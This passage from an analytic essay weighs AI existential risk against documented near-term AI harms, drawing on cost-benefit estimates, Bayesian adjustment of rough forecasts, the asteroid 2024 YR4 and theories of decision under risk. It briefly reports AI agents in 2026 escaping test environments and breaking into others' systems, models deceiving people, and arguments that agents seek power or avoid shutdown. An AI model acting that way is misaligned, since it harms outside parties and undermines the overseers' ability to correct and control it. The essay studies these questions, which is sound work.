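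### A cost-benefit test for governments

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (in *Essays on Longtermism*, 2025), Shulman and Thornley also base their case on the interests of people now alive. They propose measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, which they estimate would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume that these measures would lower the risk of a global catastrophe during that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people.

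A catastrophe of that size would kill at least five in nine people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average. Valuing each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, gives $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years, as if all the benefit came at the end, leaves $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. On these assumptions, the package is worth buying even if only Americans alive today count.

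AI is a small part of the package. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and most of the money goes to biological defences. Under their valuation, the AI spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 0.002 percentage points, or one in 50,000. That is a small reduction, but they have no measurement to show that the spending would achieve it. They defend their estimate of the risk reduction from the whole package by imagining a huge number of worlds like ours and judging that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them.

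Shulman and Thornley disagree with Jones mostly about how much spending can reduce the risk. Their package costs about 1.3% of a year's American GDP. In Jones's baseline, that much spending would lower the risk by less than 0.005 percentage points, so Shulman and Thornley assume an effect more than 20 times as large. Their package also covers two other dangers, and some of its measures are concrete, such as better protective equipment and monitoring waste water for new diseases. It is much harder to name equivalent measures for a superintelligent AI that nobody has built.

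Passing a cost-benefit test doesn't show which work should come first either, since a programme to correct biased court software could pass the same test, perhaps by a wider margin.

### Why rough estimates should count for less

Estimates of AI's near-term harms are better than estimates of existential risk. Auditors can check a forecast about court software against court records, but nobody can check an estimate of how many lives an AI safety programme will save. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued on its blog in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) that such rough estimates need a large adjustment before anyone acts on them.

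He began with online reviews. Most people would rather eat at a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars than at one with three reviews averaging 5. The website BeerAdvocate applied the same idea to its rankings by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. Three perfect reviews then produce a score of 3.97, and 200 reviews averaging 4.75 produce a score of 4.70.

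For charities, Karnofsky combined a *prior*, meaning what someone would expect of a project before seeing an estimate of its value, with the estimate itself. If both the prior and the estimate's errors follow bell curves, the adjusted value is:

(m/s² + e/d²) / (1/s² + 1/d²)

The prior has mean m and standard deviation s, and the estimate e has errors with standard deviation d. The formula averages m and e, giving less weight to whichever is less certain. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, derived it for GiveWell.

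Suppose projects are typically worth 1, with a standard deviation of 1, and an analyst estimates that a new one is worth 100. If the estimate's standard error is 10, the adjusted value is (1 + 1)/(1 + 0.01), or about 2. If the standard error is 1, the adjusted value is (1 + 100)/(1 + 1), or about 50. A very high but uncertain estimate for an AI safety project may therefore deserve less weight than a modest, well-tested estimate for work on present harms.

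Choosing among many estimates makes the problem worse. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains that the option with the highest estimate will usually turn out worse than estimated, even if no single estimate is biased. If ten projects are each really worth 1, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 2.5 on average. The rougher the estimates in a field, the more likely one of them is to rank first by mistake.

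Karnofsky also rejected a common defence of bold estimates, which concedes that they are probably wrong but argues that they matter anyway. The 90–10 calculation above has this form. It gives the alarming view only a 10% chance but still uses that view's 20% figure without adjustment. A 90% discount may be far too small for a figure supported by so little evidence.

In the comments, Toby Ord agreed that rough estimates need adjusting, but said that a bell curve was the wrong prior for extreme cases, even on a logarithmic scale. The shape of the prior does make a large difference. In the example, a project worth 100 lies 99 standard deviations above the mean, so the bell curve all but rules it out before any evidence is considered. If the prior instead gives a one-in-a-million chance that the project is worth 100, the estimate with an error of 10 raises the adjusted value from about 2 to almost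 100, because an overestimate of 99 would be far rarer than one in a million.

Karnofsky thought a bell curve was more reasonable here than Ord did. His practical point still holds for a prior with a different shape if the estimate is unreliable enough. Suppose the prior gives a project a 1% chance of being worth 100 and otherwise values it at 1, and the error is as large as the estimate. An estimate of 100 then raises the chance that the project is worth 100 to only 1.6%, which gives an adjusted value of 2.6.

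People can also disagree about the prior because they make different assumptions about how much charities vary. David Barry, another commenter, started with an estimate that one kind of charity saves a life for $100 and assumed that this put it in the top 5%. If the middle 95% of charities differ in cost per life saved by a factor of 10,000, a typical charity spends about $4,500 to save a life. If they differ by a factor of 10, it spends about $260. AI safety doesn't even have an agreed group of past projects to compare with.

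The adjustment applies less well to estimates of the risk than to claims about what money achieves. A probability can't exceed 1, so a 20% estimate can be too low by at most a factor of five. Claims about how many lives a safety project will save have no such limit, and applying the adjustment to them does the most to weaken the case for focusing on existential risk.

### What surviving a dangerous century is worth

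Many people who give existential risk priority also count everyone who might live in the future. The philosopher David Thorstad shows in *High risk, low reward* that, if the risk stays high, a higher risk does not always make prevention more important.

In a simple model, each century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of all future centuries is then v(1 − r)/r. This equals the value of four centuries if the risk is 20% per century, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

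If someone lowers this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone, the chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival is worth v/r, because it secures this century and a chance at the later ones. Multiplying the two gives fv, which does not depend on r. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century of human life whether the risk is 20% or 2%. If a project instead removes one percentage point of risk, its value is lower when the risk is higher, falling from half a century at a 2% risk to a twentieth of a century at 20%.

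Pessimists can avoid this by holding that the danger is temporary, a view called the *time of perils* hypothesis. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth. If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1% per century, the cut is worth 16 centuries of human life. The cut is worth 2.8 centuries if the danger lasts ten centuries, and only 0.1 if it lasts 50. He finds little reason to expect such a large and early fall in risk. He says that hopes of humanity becoming wiser are vague, and that a richer society might spend more on safety but would also have more dangerous technology.

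Thorstad leaves out the important possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to him, argues that superintelligence may be a danger humanity faces only once. If people survive its arrival, a well-behaved system might also protect them from other threats. The reply puts the chance that something secures humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%.

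Even that could be enough, because expected value averages over the possible cases. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the cut is worth 16 centuries and a 90% chance that the danger is permanent, which makes the cut worth 0.1 centuries. The average is about 1.7 centuries, 17 times the value under permanent danger. With a 0.5% chance instead of 10%, the average falls to about 0.18 centuries. When the reply was challenged on why the chance should be 5% and not 0.5%, the only defence offered was personal judgement.

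Uncertainty about the yearly risk of extinction also matters because the chance of long-term survival isn't linear in that risk. The economist Nicholas Stern's review of climate change assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, which gives humanity a one in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought Stern's figure was at least ten times too high. At 0.01% a year, the chance of surviving that long is 37%. Someone who finds the two yearly figures equally believable should average the two chances of survival, which gives about 18%. Averaging the yearly risks first would give only 0.4%.

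Tarsney explains in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that the longer a civilisation has lasted, the more likely it is that its yearly risk was low all along, so the average risk falls with time. This makes the distant future more valuable than it would be under a single middling estimate of the risk. Neither this effect nor Thorstad's argument changes calculations that count only people now alive.

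### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

When expected value calculations include the distant future, the stakes can become so large that almost any chance of affecting them seems to outweigh everything else. In *Pascal's mugging*, the standard illustration, a stranger asks for $10 and threatens to use magic to harm an unimaginable number of people if refused. However unlikely the threat is, the stranger can name a number large enough that paying has the higher expected value.

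Karnofsky's formula can avoid this problem. With a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a claim of size X whose error is also X has an adjusted value of X/(X² + 1), which is about 0.1 when X is 10 and about 0.001 when X is 1,000. Once X exceeds 1, a larger claimed threat therefore deserves less attention. But this result again depends on the bell-shaped prior, and on the error growing as fast as the claim.

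Some real donations have a very small chance of doing a very large amount of good. Tarsney assumes that humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next thousand years by at least one percentage point if it devoted all its resources to the task. If every dollar contributes equally, $1 million raises that chance by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one in 50 trillion. He compares this with a way of helping people now that buys 3,000 years of healthy life for the same money. For the two to have equal expected value, humanity's survival would have to be worth 1.5 × 10¹⁷ years of healthy life, roughly what today's population would live through in 19 million years.

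Tarsney calls his figure an extremely cautious lower bound. In a talk about the paper, he said the case for putting the far future first mostly holds up, but may depend heavily on very small probabilities of astronomical payoffs. People who refuse to gamble on such small probabilities can reject the conclusion without disputing his arithmetic.

However, if everyone ignores small probabilities, a group can miss the chance to reduce a risk substantially. Suppose 10,000 donors could each lower the risk of extinction by one in a million. Together they would lower it by one percentage point, but if each ignored chances that small, none would give.

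The worry is also weaker for governments than for individual donors. A 5% risk of extinction isn't tiny, and neither is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction that Shulman and Thornley expect from their package. They still want governments to leave the vast future out of the calculation, because counting it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for minute reductions in risk, and voters would not put up with that.

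Leaving it out weakens the case for the package. By their cautious figures, spending $1 million on the package would save about 11 lives worldwide on average, or about 440 years of life if each person saved had 40 years left. Their preferred estimate of the package's effect is five times higher, which gives about 2,200 years. Both figures are below the 3,000 years that Tarsney assumes the same money would save if spent on helping people now. Preventing catastrophes could therefore be a good use of American public money and still do less for living people than the best alternatives.

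## Whether AI catastrophe is too speculative to act on

Rough estimates deserve less weight than good ones, but some critics go further and say that governments should not act on estimates of AI catastrophe at all. As a case for putting near-term harms first, the argument runs:

1. Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe rest on neither a record of similar events nor a precise model.
2. Anyone who makes demands on public attention needs a well-grounded estimate, or else reasons that other people cannot reasonably reject.
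3. The near-term harms of AI are documented.
4. Near-term harms should therefore come first.

Most of the support for the premises about estimates and justification comes from *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024). They returned to the subject in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2025), which describes AI as a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet. They object to basing public policy on forecasts of extinction, but not to making such forecasts as an academic exercise.

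### Where the probabilities come from

Narayanan and Kapoor recognise three ways to arrive at a probability. An insurer uses a *reference class*, a set of similar past events, such as crashes among drivers in the same city. A poker player uses a model of the deck to calculate the odds of a flush. Forecasters who have neither a reference class nor a model have to rely on personal judgment.

Some people think that forecasts of AI catastrophe can rest only on judgment. People have proposed the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but none of these helps to predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Some models estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the brain's. Even if that assumption is right, these models don't estimate whether people could control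 such an AI.

Judgments also vary enormously. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months estimating extinction risks and trying to persuade each other. Few of them changed their minds, although the organisers paid for successful persuasion. These were their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

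| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record is almost no evidence of skill at predicting rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. They calculate that it would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster is worse.

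That figure is far too pessimistic because it assumes that the two people answer different questions and that few of the questions are about rare events. If both answer the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, about 1,400 questions are enough under the same scoring rule. Someone could run such a test, but it wouldn't show that a person who is good at predicting rare floods or bank failures is also good at predicting what a superintelligent machine would do.

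If governments must rely on someone's estimates, Narayanan and Kapoor would choose the superforecasters, because trained forecasters have outperformed subject experts in past research. But Todd's review of 18 months of predictions found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress the most. Although those predictions were about what AI can do rather than extinction, the errors weaken the case for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3%.

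The premise about missing grounds is therefore largely right, but it also applies to many other risks that governments worry about. Narayanan and Kapoor give a 10% chance of nuclear war within a decade as an example of a risk that isn't speculative. No two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a nuclear war, so that estimate has no proper reference class either. Few people would conclude that governments should stop trying to prevent nuclear war. As Price points out, imprecise and contested probabilities are normal in risk management, and people have to use them whenever doing nothing is one of the options.

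### Reasons that others can reject

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on moral grounds that, in a liberal democracy, the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Suppose a government bans companies from releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify. The ban would restrict people who wanted to use those models, so the government owes them an explanation. A forecaster's estimate that the risk is 5% is a poor explanation if the forecaster cannot say how they arrived at it.

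Narayanan and Kapoor think this explains some of the opposition to California's 2024 AI safety bill. Some opponents were companies protecting their interests. But the two say that many of the scholars who also opposed it believed the government was exceeding its authority, because the reasons given for the bill would convince only people who already accepted its unstated assumptions.

This principle is about coercion, however, and most demands for attention are not coercive. A grant to study whether AI systems deceive their testers, for example, does not ban anything. Narayanan and Kapoor want more money for research on AI's risks and consider research funding a good area for compromise between the two camps. A person could accept everything they say about bans and still want a large share of research money and public debate to go to extinction risk.

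The principle can also support restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the absence of restrictions as a default that needs no justification. But someone who hears from leading scientists that a product might kill her could reasonably reject a policy that lets companies build it without asking her. The companies' freedom to build it would then need justification too.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the burden of evidence falls on those who want restrictions. They therefore discuss at length why forecasters might overestimate the risk, for example because worried people are more likely to take up forecasting, and set aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate it. Yet they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That claim has no reference class either, and a commenter on the essay asked how they could know it if forecasts are so unreliable.

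### When "if" turns into "then"

The complaint about speculation predates the current dispute and earlier targeted nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules. In *If and Then*, the philosopher of science Nordmann (2007) accused ethicists of a sleight of hand that turns an improbable future into something to prepare for. They begin with a possible technology ("if we could stop ageing") and continue with a consequence that seems to need attention now ("then withholding the treatment would be like murder"). Nordmann called ethical concern a scarce resource that people should not waste on incredible futures while current developments go unexamined.

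One of Nordmann's examples is a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words using signals from the brain. The devices' speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 a few years later, and according to the workshop's draft minutes, they might match natural speech by 2020 if they kept improving at a similar rate. Nordmann saw no reason to assume that the trend would continue. The devices missed that date, but in 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford used a brain implant to turn a woman's attempted speech into text at 62 words a minute, about 40% of the speed of ordinary conversation. It was still reasonable to think about the technology in advance.

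Nordmann also criticised Nick Bostrom, who had written that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI was "making a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Nordmann accused him of treating uncertain outcomes as equally probable, and compared this reversal of the burden of proof to the tactics of creationists. But Bostrom claimed only that nobody should rule out human-level AI by 2050, not that the two outcomes were equally likely. His claim now looks like an understatement, since several of the forecasters who most recently revised their dates give much stronger AI a good chance of arriving before 2028.

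Nordmann was right that people forget the "if". Suppose superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving by 2035, and a 20% chance of killing everyone if it does. The risk that it arrives by then and kills everyone is 2%. People who discuss the 20% at length can easily come to believe that it is the whole risk, an estimate ten times too high. They can correct this by multiplying by the probability that superintelligence arrives, and still discuss what would follow.

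Limiting ethics to current or likely developments would also leave scientists without advice about where their work might lead until it was already there, when it is often harder to change course. The rule also selects problems by how likely they are, when it makes more sense to ask how much good an hour of work on them would do. An hour spent on an unlikely disaster can do more good than an hour spent on a certain but minor harm, and the reverse can also be true. Armin Grunwald, another philosopher of technology, took a middle position. He saw a place for speculation about future technologies if people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on, but he would not call it applied ethics.

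Nordmann gave global warming as an example of a well-handled danger. The public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or at least highly plausible, and then looked for ways to slow it. That order works when the evidence arrives well before the damage, but less well when the clearest evidence of a danger might be the catastrophe itself.

### How low the bar should be

Price's rule, which he sums up as "big bang, low bar", is that worse disasters deserve attention at lower probabilities. The simplest way to make the rule exact is to set the bar at a constant expected loss. By the engineers' figures, a *Challenger* launch had an expected loss of 0.07 lives, which was plainly enough to deserve attention. A threat to 8 billion people has the same expected loss at a probability of about one in 114 billion, a bar that almost any story about the end of the world would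 meet.

Price suggests the safety record of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from species-threatening AI. Even the superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38% is 38,000 times that. The comparison is loose, since one figure covers a single flight and the other covers most of a century, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters.

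He also considers the objection that his rule leads to Pascal's mugging, in which a big enough threat, however unlikely, justifies anything. He answers that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. But Narayanan and Kapoor say those probabilities have no basis. They point out that if two people announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, nobody would take it seriously without evidence.

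But Price needs to show only that nobody can be confident that the risk is below the bar, which doesn't require the claimed probabilities to be accurate. Their unreliability even helps him, because if nobody can say whether the risk is 0.01% or 10%, it is hard to see how anyone could be sure that it is less than one in a million. AI also differs from the aliens in that many of the scientists who know the technology best are worried about it, and companies are openly trying to build the machines in question.

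Price therefore puts the burden of proof on people who want to set the danger aside, while Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who want to restrict AI. These positions are compatible. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observes that an emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. Both are trying to avoid the worse mistake. Looking into a possible catastrophe is like admitting a patient with chest pains, because a false alarm does little harm. Banning a technology is more like convicting a defendant, because a mistake seriously harms people who did nothing wrong.

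### An asteroid with a 2% chance of hitting Earth

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk *speculative* if its true probability may turn out to be zero once more is known. Their example is the asteroid 2024 YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already on a path that would either hit or miss, so the 2% reflected only the limits of their measurements. In catastrophic misalignment, an advanced AI causes disaster by acting against its developers' or users' intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this risk speculative too, because it depends on assumptions about AI that research might show to be false.

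Astronomers tracked the asteroid 2024 YR4 closely even though the threat it posed was speculative. A telescope in Chile discovered it on 27 December 2024. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026), in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, count 504 observations by 63 observing stations in less than six months. When the asteroid became too faint for smaller telescopes, astronomers used some of the largest in the world, including the Very Large Telescope in Chile and the Keck Observatory in Hawaii. They also used the James Webb Space Telescope and searched archives for old images that might happen to show the asteroid.

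The estimated probability of impact rose to a peak of 3.1% on 18 February 2025, according to AAS Nova's *An Update on Asteroid 2024 YR4 from JWST* (2025), and the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) gave the all-clear on 24 February. Such a rise is normal even when an asteroid is going to miss. If the possible paths cover a strip 100 Earths wide, with Earth somewhere inside it, and all paths are equally likely, the chance of impact is 1%. If better measurements narrow the strip to 32 Earths and Earth is still inside it, the chance rises to about 3%. Once the strip narrows enough to leave Earth outside, the chance drops to zero.

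YR4 is about 60 metres across, large enough to devastate a region but too small to threaten humanity. Astronomers kept observing it after ruling out a collision with Earth in 2032, because it still had a 4% chance of hitting the Moon, and the debris might have damaged satellites. Two Webb telescope observations in February 2026 showed that it will also miss the Moon, by more than 20,000 km (De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026, *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*). Without those observations, astronomers would have had to wait until 2028 for another good look.

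If a 2% chance of regional damage justifies this much effort, a similar chance of extinction surely justifies a serious investigation, even if the risk is speculative. The response was also proportionate. IAWN (2025) had agreed to issue a warning once the chance of impact reached 1%, but the threshold for planning on the ground was 10%, so a 3% chance led to a warning but no evacuation.

This case differs from AI in two important ways. Both involve speculative estimates, but the 2% was very well grounded because it came from orbital mechanics, while estimates of AI catastrophe are poorly grounded. Astronomers also knew exactly which measurements would settle the matter and had them within two months, whereas no comparable measurement can show whether a future AI will be controllable. These differences make it harder to know what research to pay for, but they don't make the question less worth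 investigating, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want governments to make reducing uncertainty a main goal of AI policy.

### Precaution and its own risks

The *precautionary principle* is the best-known rule for dealing with dangers that scientists have not confirmed. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version rules out only one reason for delay, and leaves open how likely a threat must be and how much to spend on it.

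The 1998 Wingspread Statement, a stronger version of the precautionary principle, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out a potentially dangerous activity. Applied to AI, it would require a company to show that a new model is safe before building it, rather than requiring critics to show that the model is dangerous.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to strong versions of the precautionary principle because precautions have risks too. A country that gives up nuclear power to avoid accidents may burn more coal, and coal smoke kills people. If the principle forbids anything that might cause serious harm, it forbids both building the reactor and cancelling it, so it cannot guide the choice.

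Narayanan and Kapoor raise the same problem for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences and bans on open models. These policies would leave fewer companies in the market. If most products then relied on the same few models, a flaw in one model would affect every product built on it, much as worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s. Fewer outside researchers would be able to study the most capable systems. Defenders might also lose useful tools, since AI can find flaws in software before attackers do.

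Some of these side effects could also be existential. Suppose a licensing law cuts the chance of an AI takeover by 0.5 percentage points but adds 0.2 points to the chance that one company or government gains permanent control over everyone else. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the law is worth having, though it would make humanity less safe if the figures were reversed. Under the strong principle, both passing and rejecting the law would be wrong, so the only way to choose is to compare the two risks, which requires the kind of estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

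The Rio Declaration's version of the precautionary principle avoids this objection because it covers only cost-effective measures, and a measure that creates a larger risk than it removes is not cost-effective. It gives good support to research, monitoring and emergency planning, which have few dangerous side effects. It gives much less support to a ban, unless someone can show that the ban would create less risk than it removes.

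### What counts as speculative after 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary testing to catch dangerous systems early. They imagine a robot whose owner tells it to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important.

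In 2026 AI agents left their test environments and broke into other organisations' computer systems. This is a problem for the argument, which assumes that a system can fail a test without hurting anyone outside the test. One part of the catastrophe scenario, in which AI systems do harm beyond the limits their developers meant to set, is now documented. But the companies found out what had happened, and nothing suggests that the agents were trying to take power from humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor had already accepted in 2025 that leading models sometimes deceive people, and treated this as an engineering problem.

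The more surprising the incidents would be if AI were controllable, the more they should change someone's mind. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI will be uncontrollable. If she thinks such incidents are three times as likely with uncontrollable AI as with controllable AI, her odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. If she thinks they are only 1.2 times as likely, because all new software has security failures, her probability rises to about 12%. The incidents are evidence in both cases, but people will disagree about how strong it is.

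Thorstad's philosophy paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026) challenges the theory behind fears of AI catastrophe. The theory is that AI systems with almost any goal will seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together: that power may be useful for many goals, that intelligent agents may therefore tend to pursue it, and that they may pursue it so far that they permanently disempower humanity. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, which is much stronger than the others. As an example, Thorstad says money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

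He also criticises a 2021 mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which seems to show that most possible agents would avoid being switched off. In a simplified version, an agent can shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. If the four states have different values, there are 24 ways to rank them. Shutting down comes first in only six, so in the other 18 the agent prefers to stay on.

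Thorstad asks what happens if designers replace the shutdown state with a "Dreamland" of many harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. With ten such states and the same three alternatives, a harmless state ranks first in 10 of 13 cases. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose Dreamland. Hardly anyone would rely on that as a safety measure, which suggests that counting possible preferences is a poor way to predict a trained system's preferences.

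This is a good objection to a proof, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. Thorstad concludes only that the leading arguments fail to establish the strong claim. Some of his evidence about real systems is also weak. He asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused for the right moral reasons. The refusal shows that the model could recognise a monstrous plan when someone described it, but not how a far more capable agent will behave during a long task. The incidents of 2026 are more relevant to that question.

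Thorstad adds that no known case of an AI learning the wrong goal comes close to the kind needed for catastrophe. The search for the asteroid YR4 shows why this is only mildly reassuring. In 2016, an American telescope had photographed the part of the sky where the asteroid would have been if it were going to hit Earth. Micheli and colleagues report that several people searched the images and found nothing. But the asteroid would have been barely bright enough to show up, so astronomers did not count this as proof that Earth was safe. Similarly, not finding catastrophic goals in systems too weak to act on them is limited evidence about stronger systems.

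### How well documented the near-term harms are

Some near-term harms are as well documented as the argument claims. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program from the company Epic meant to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. Anyone with access to the records can count those missed cases. One signal the program had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little use for an early warning.

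Other harms are much harder to measure. The effect of AI on jobs depends partly on how much work people do with it, and even that is uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI, such as chatbots, in August 2024. Most of them used it infrequently, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

The top of that range is seven times the bottom, and even an exact figure would not measure how many people had lost work. Copywriters and translators have seen substantial job losses, according to the same essay, but in many other occupations AI tends to help professionals modestly without replacing them.

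Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that little is known about how criminals and other attackers actually use AI, and that the main database of AI incidents depends on what journalists choose to report. Research on the harms of social media is still inconclusive and contested, even though billions of people have used it for years.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that if AI is a normal technology, its most important harms include growing inequality, the erosion of trust, the decline of the free press and democratic backsliding. All of these have historical precedents, unlike superintelligence. But nobody has a precise model of how much AI will add to them, and experts disagree about that too. If only well-grounded estimates could justify public attention, governments would have to ignore much of this list along with extinction. That would leave harms like sepsis cases that AI misses, which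 are real but much smaller.

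## Aversion to risk and to unknown probabilities

Someone can accept that work on existential risk has the higher expected value and still prefer to fund work on AI's near-term harms because its benefit seems more certain. Many people prefer a sure good to a gamble, and known odds to unknown ones. These preferences can favour either priority, depending on whether people are cautious about the good they do themselves or about how the world turns out.

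Two imaginary programmes have the same budget. Programme A is certain to save 100 lives, for instance by replacing hospital software that misses cases of sepsis. Programme B reduces the risk of human extinction, whatever it is, by one 100,000th of its value. Nobody knows that risk, but it lies between 0 and 20%. With 8 billion people alive, B saves nobody if the risk is zero and 0.2 × 8 billion ÷ 100,000 = 16,000 lives in expectation if it is 20%.

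A person with a single estimate of the risk can compare expected values. The programmes tie if the risk is 0.125%, where B also saves 100 lives on average. At the superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38%, B saves about 300 on average, and at the AI experts' 3% it saves 2,400. A person would prefer A only if they put the risk below 0.125% or had some reason to depart from expected value.

### Caution about gambles

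Suppose a donor can save 100 people for certain, or flip a coin and save either 300 or nobody. The coin flip saves 150 on average, but many people would take the sure 100. Economists usually explain such caution about money by saying that each extra dollar matters less to a person than the one before. That explanation doesn't apply to lives, because the 300th person saved matters as much as the first.

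The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a rule that permits caution anyway, *risk-weighted expected utility*. List the possible outcomes from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ. The value of a gamble is then:

x₁ + w(p₂)(x₂ − x₁) + … + w(pₙ)(xₙ − xₙ₋₁)

Here p₂ is the chance of doing at least as well as x₂, and so on up to pₙ. The function w sets how much each improvement on the worst outcome counts. With w(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use w(p) = p², which makes the coin flip worth 0.5² × 300 = 75 lives, less than the sure 100. Buchak thinks people can rationally differ over w.

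At a risk of 0.125%, the two programmes have equal expected value, but B has only a one in 80 million chance of preventing extinction. A donor who is cautious about the difference she makes, and so weights that chance by p², will value B at about a millionth of a life.

A donor who is cautious about the world takes human extinction as her baseline and values improvements on it. Without B, the chance of survival is 99.875%. Adding one in 80 million to a probability so close to 1 raises its square by about twice that amount. B is therefore worth about 200 lives to her, while A is still worth 100. She reasons like a homeowner who buys fire insurance even though the average policy costs more than it pays out.

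In 2023 Buchak compared programmes that add a small good for certain, programmes that make a disaster less likely, and programmes that make some hugely good outcome more likely. If all have the same expected value, people who are risk-averse about how the world turns out will rank preventing disaster first and pursuing the hugely good outcome last. People who like risk will reverse that order. Neither group ranks the certain good first, even though certainty is the usual argument for near-term work. The result assumes that benefits and losses to different people add up, so that extinction is far worse than a world that still has poverty and untreated disease.

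### Caution about unknown odds

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a puzzle about aversion to unknown probabilities, as distinct from aversion to risk. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions. A player wins $100 by drawing a ball of a named colour. Many people prefer the urn with known proportions whichever colour wins. No single probability can explain this. Someone who prefers the known urn when black wins must think black's chance in the unknown urn is below one half. If she also prefers the known urn when red wins, she must think the same of red, but the two chances have to add up to 1.

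*Alpha-maximin* is a rule for people who have a range of probabilities instead of one. It takes the expected value of an act under every probability in the range, then mixes the worst and the best:

value = α × worst + (1 − α) × best

The number α runs from 0 for a complete optimist to 1 for a complete pessimist. (Buchak attaches α to the best value instead.) Suppose the player thinks the chance of drawing each colour from the unknown urn could be anything from 40% to 60%. A bet on that urn is worth between $40 and $60, so its value under the rule is 60 − 20α dollars. A bet on the known urn is worth $50, so she prefers it whenever α is above 0.5.

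When the rule is applied to the number of lives a donor saves, A has a value of 100 and B has a value of 16,000(1 − α). A completely pessimistic donor (α = 1) considers only the case in which B saves nobody, so she picks A. But at α = 0.9, B still counts as 1,600 lives, and A has the higher value only when α exceeds 0.99. An ordinary dislike of unknown odds is therefore not enough to justify A in this example.

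Caution about the total death toll leads to the opposite choice. Treat the 100 people whom A would save as additional to the 8 billion:

| Risk of extinction | Expected deaths with A | Expected deaths with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 |
| 20% | 1,600,000,000 | 1,599,984,100 |

The worst case is now a 20% risk whichever programme the donor picks, and expected deaths in that case are 15,900 lower with B. A complete pessimist therefore chooses B, and so does anyone else whose α is above about 0.006.

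### Whether to care about one's own difference

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that wanting to make a difference and wanting to make the world better are distinct aims, though donors often talk as if they were the same. They also argue that caution is compatible with pure benevolence only when it applies to how well the world goes, rather than to how much difference the donor makes. In their opening example, Jacinta sees a drowning child and jumps in ahead of Abdullah, who is better placed to help, because she wants to be the rescuer. She would avoid this mistake by comparing what happens if she acts with what happens if she doesn't.

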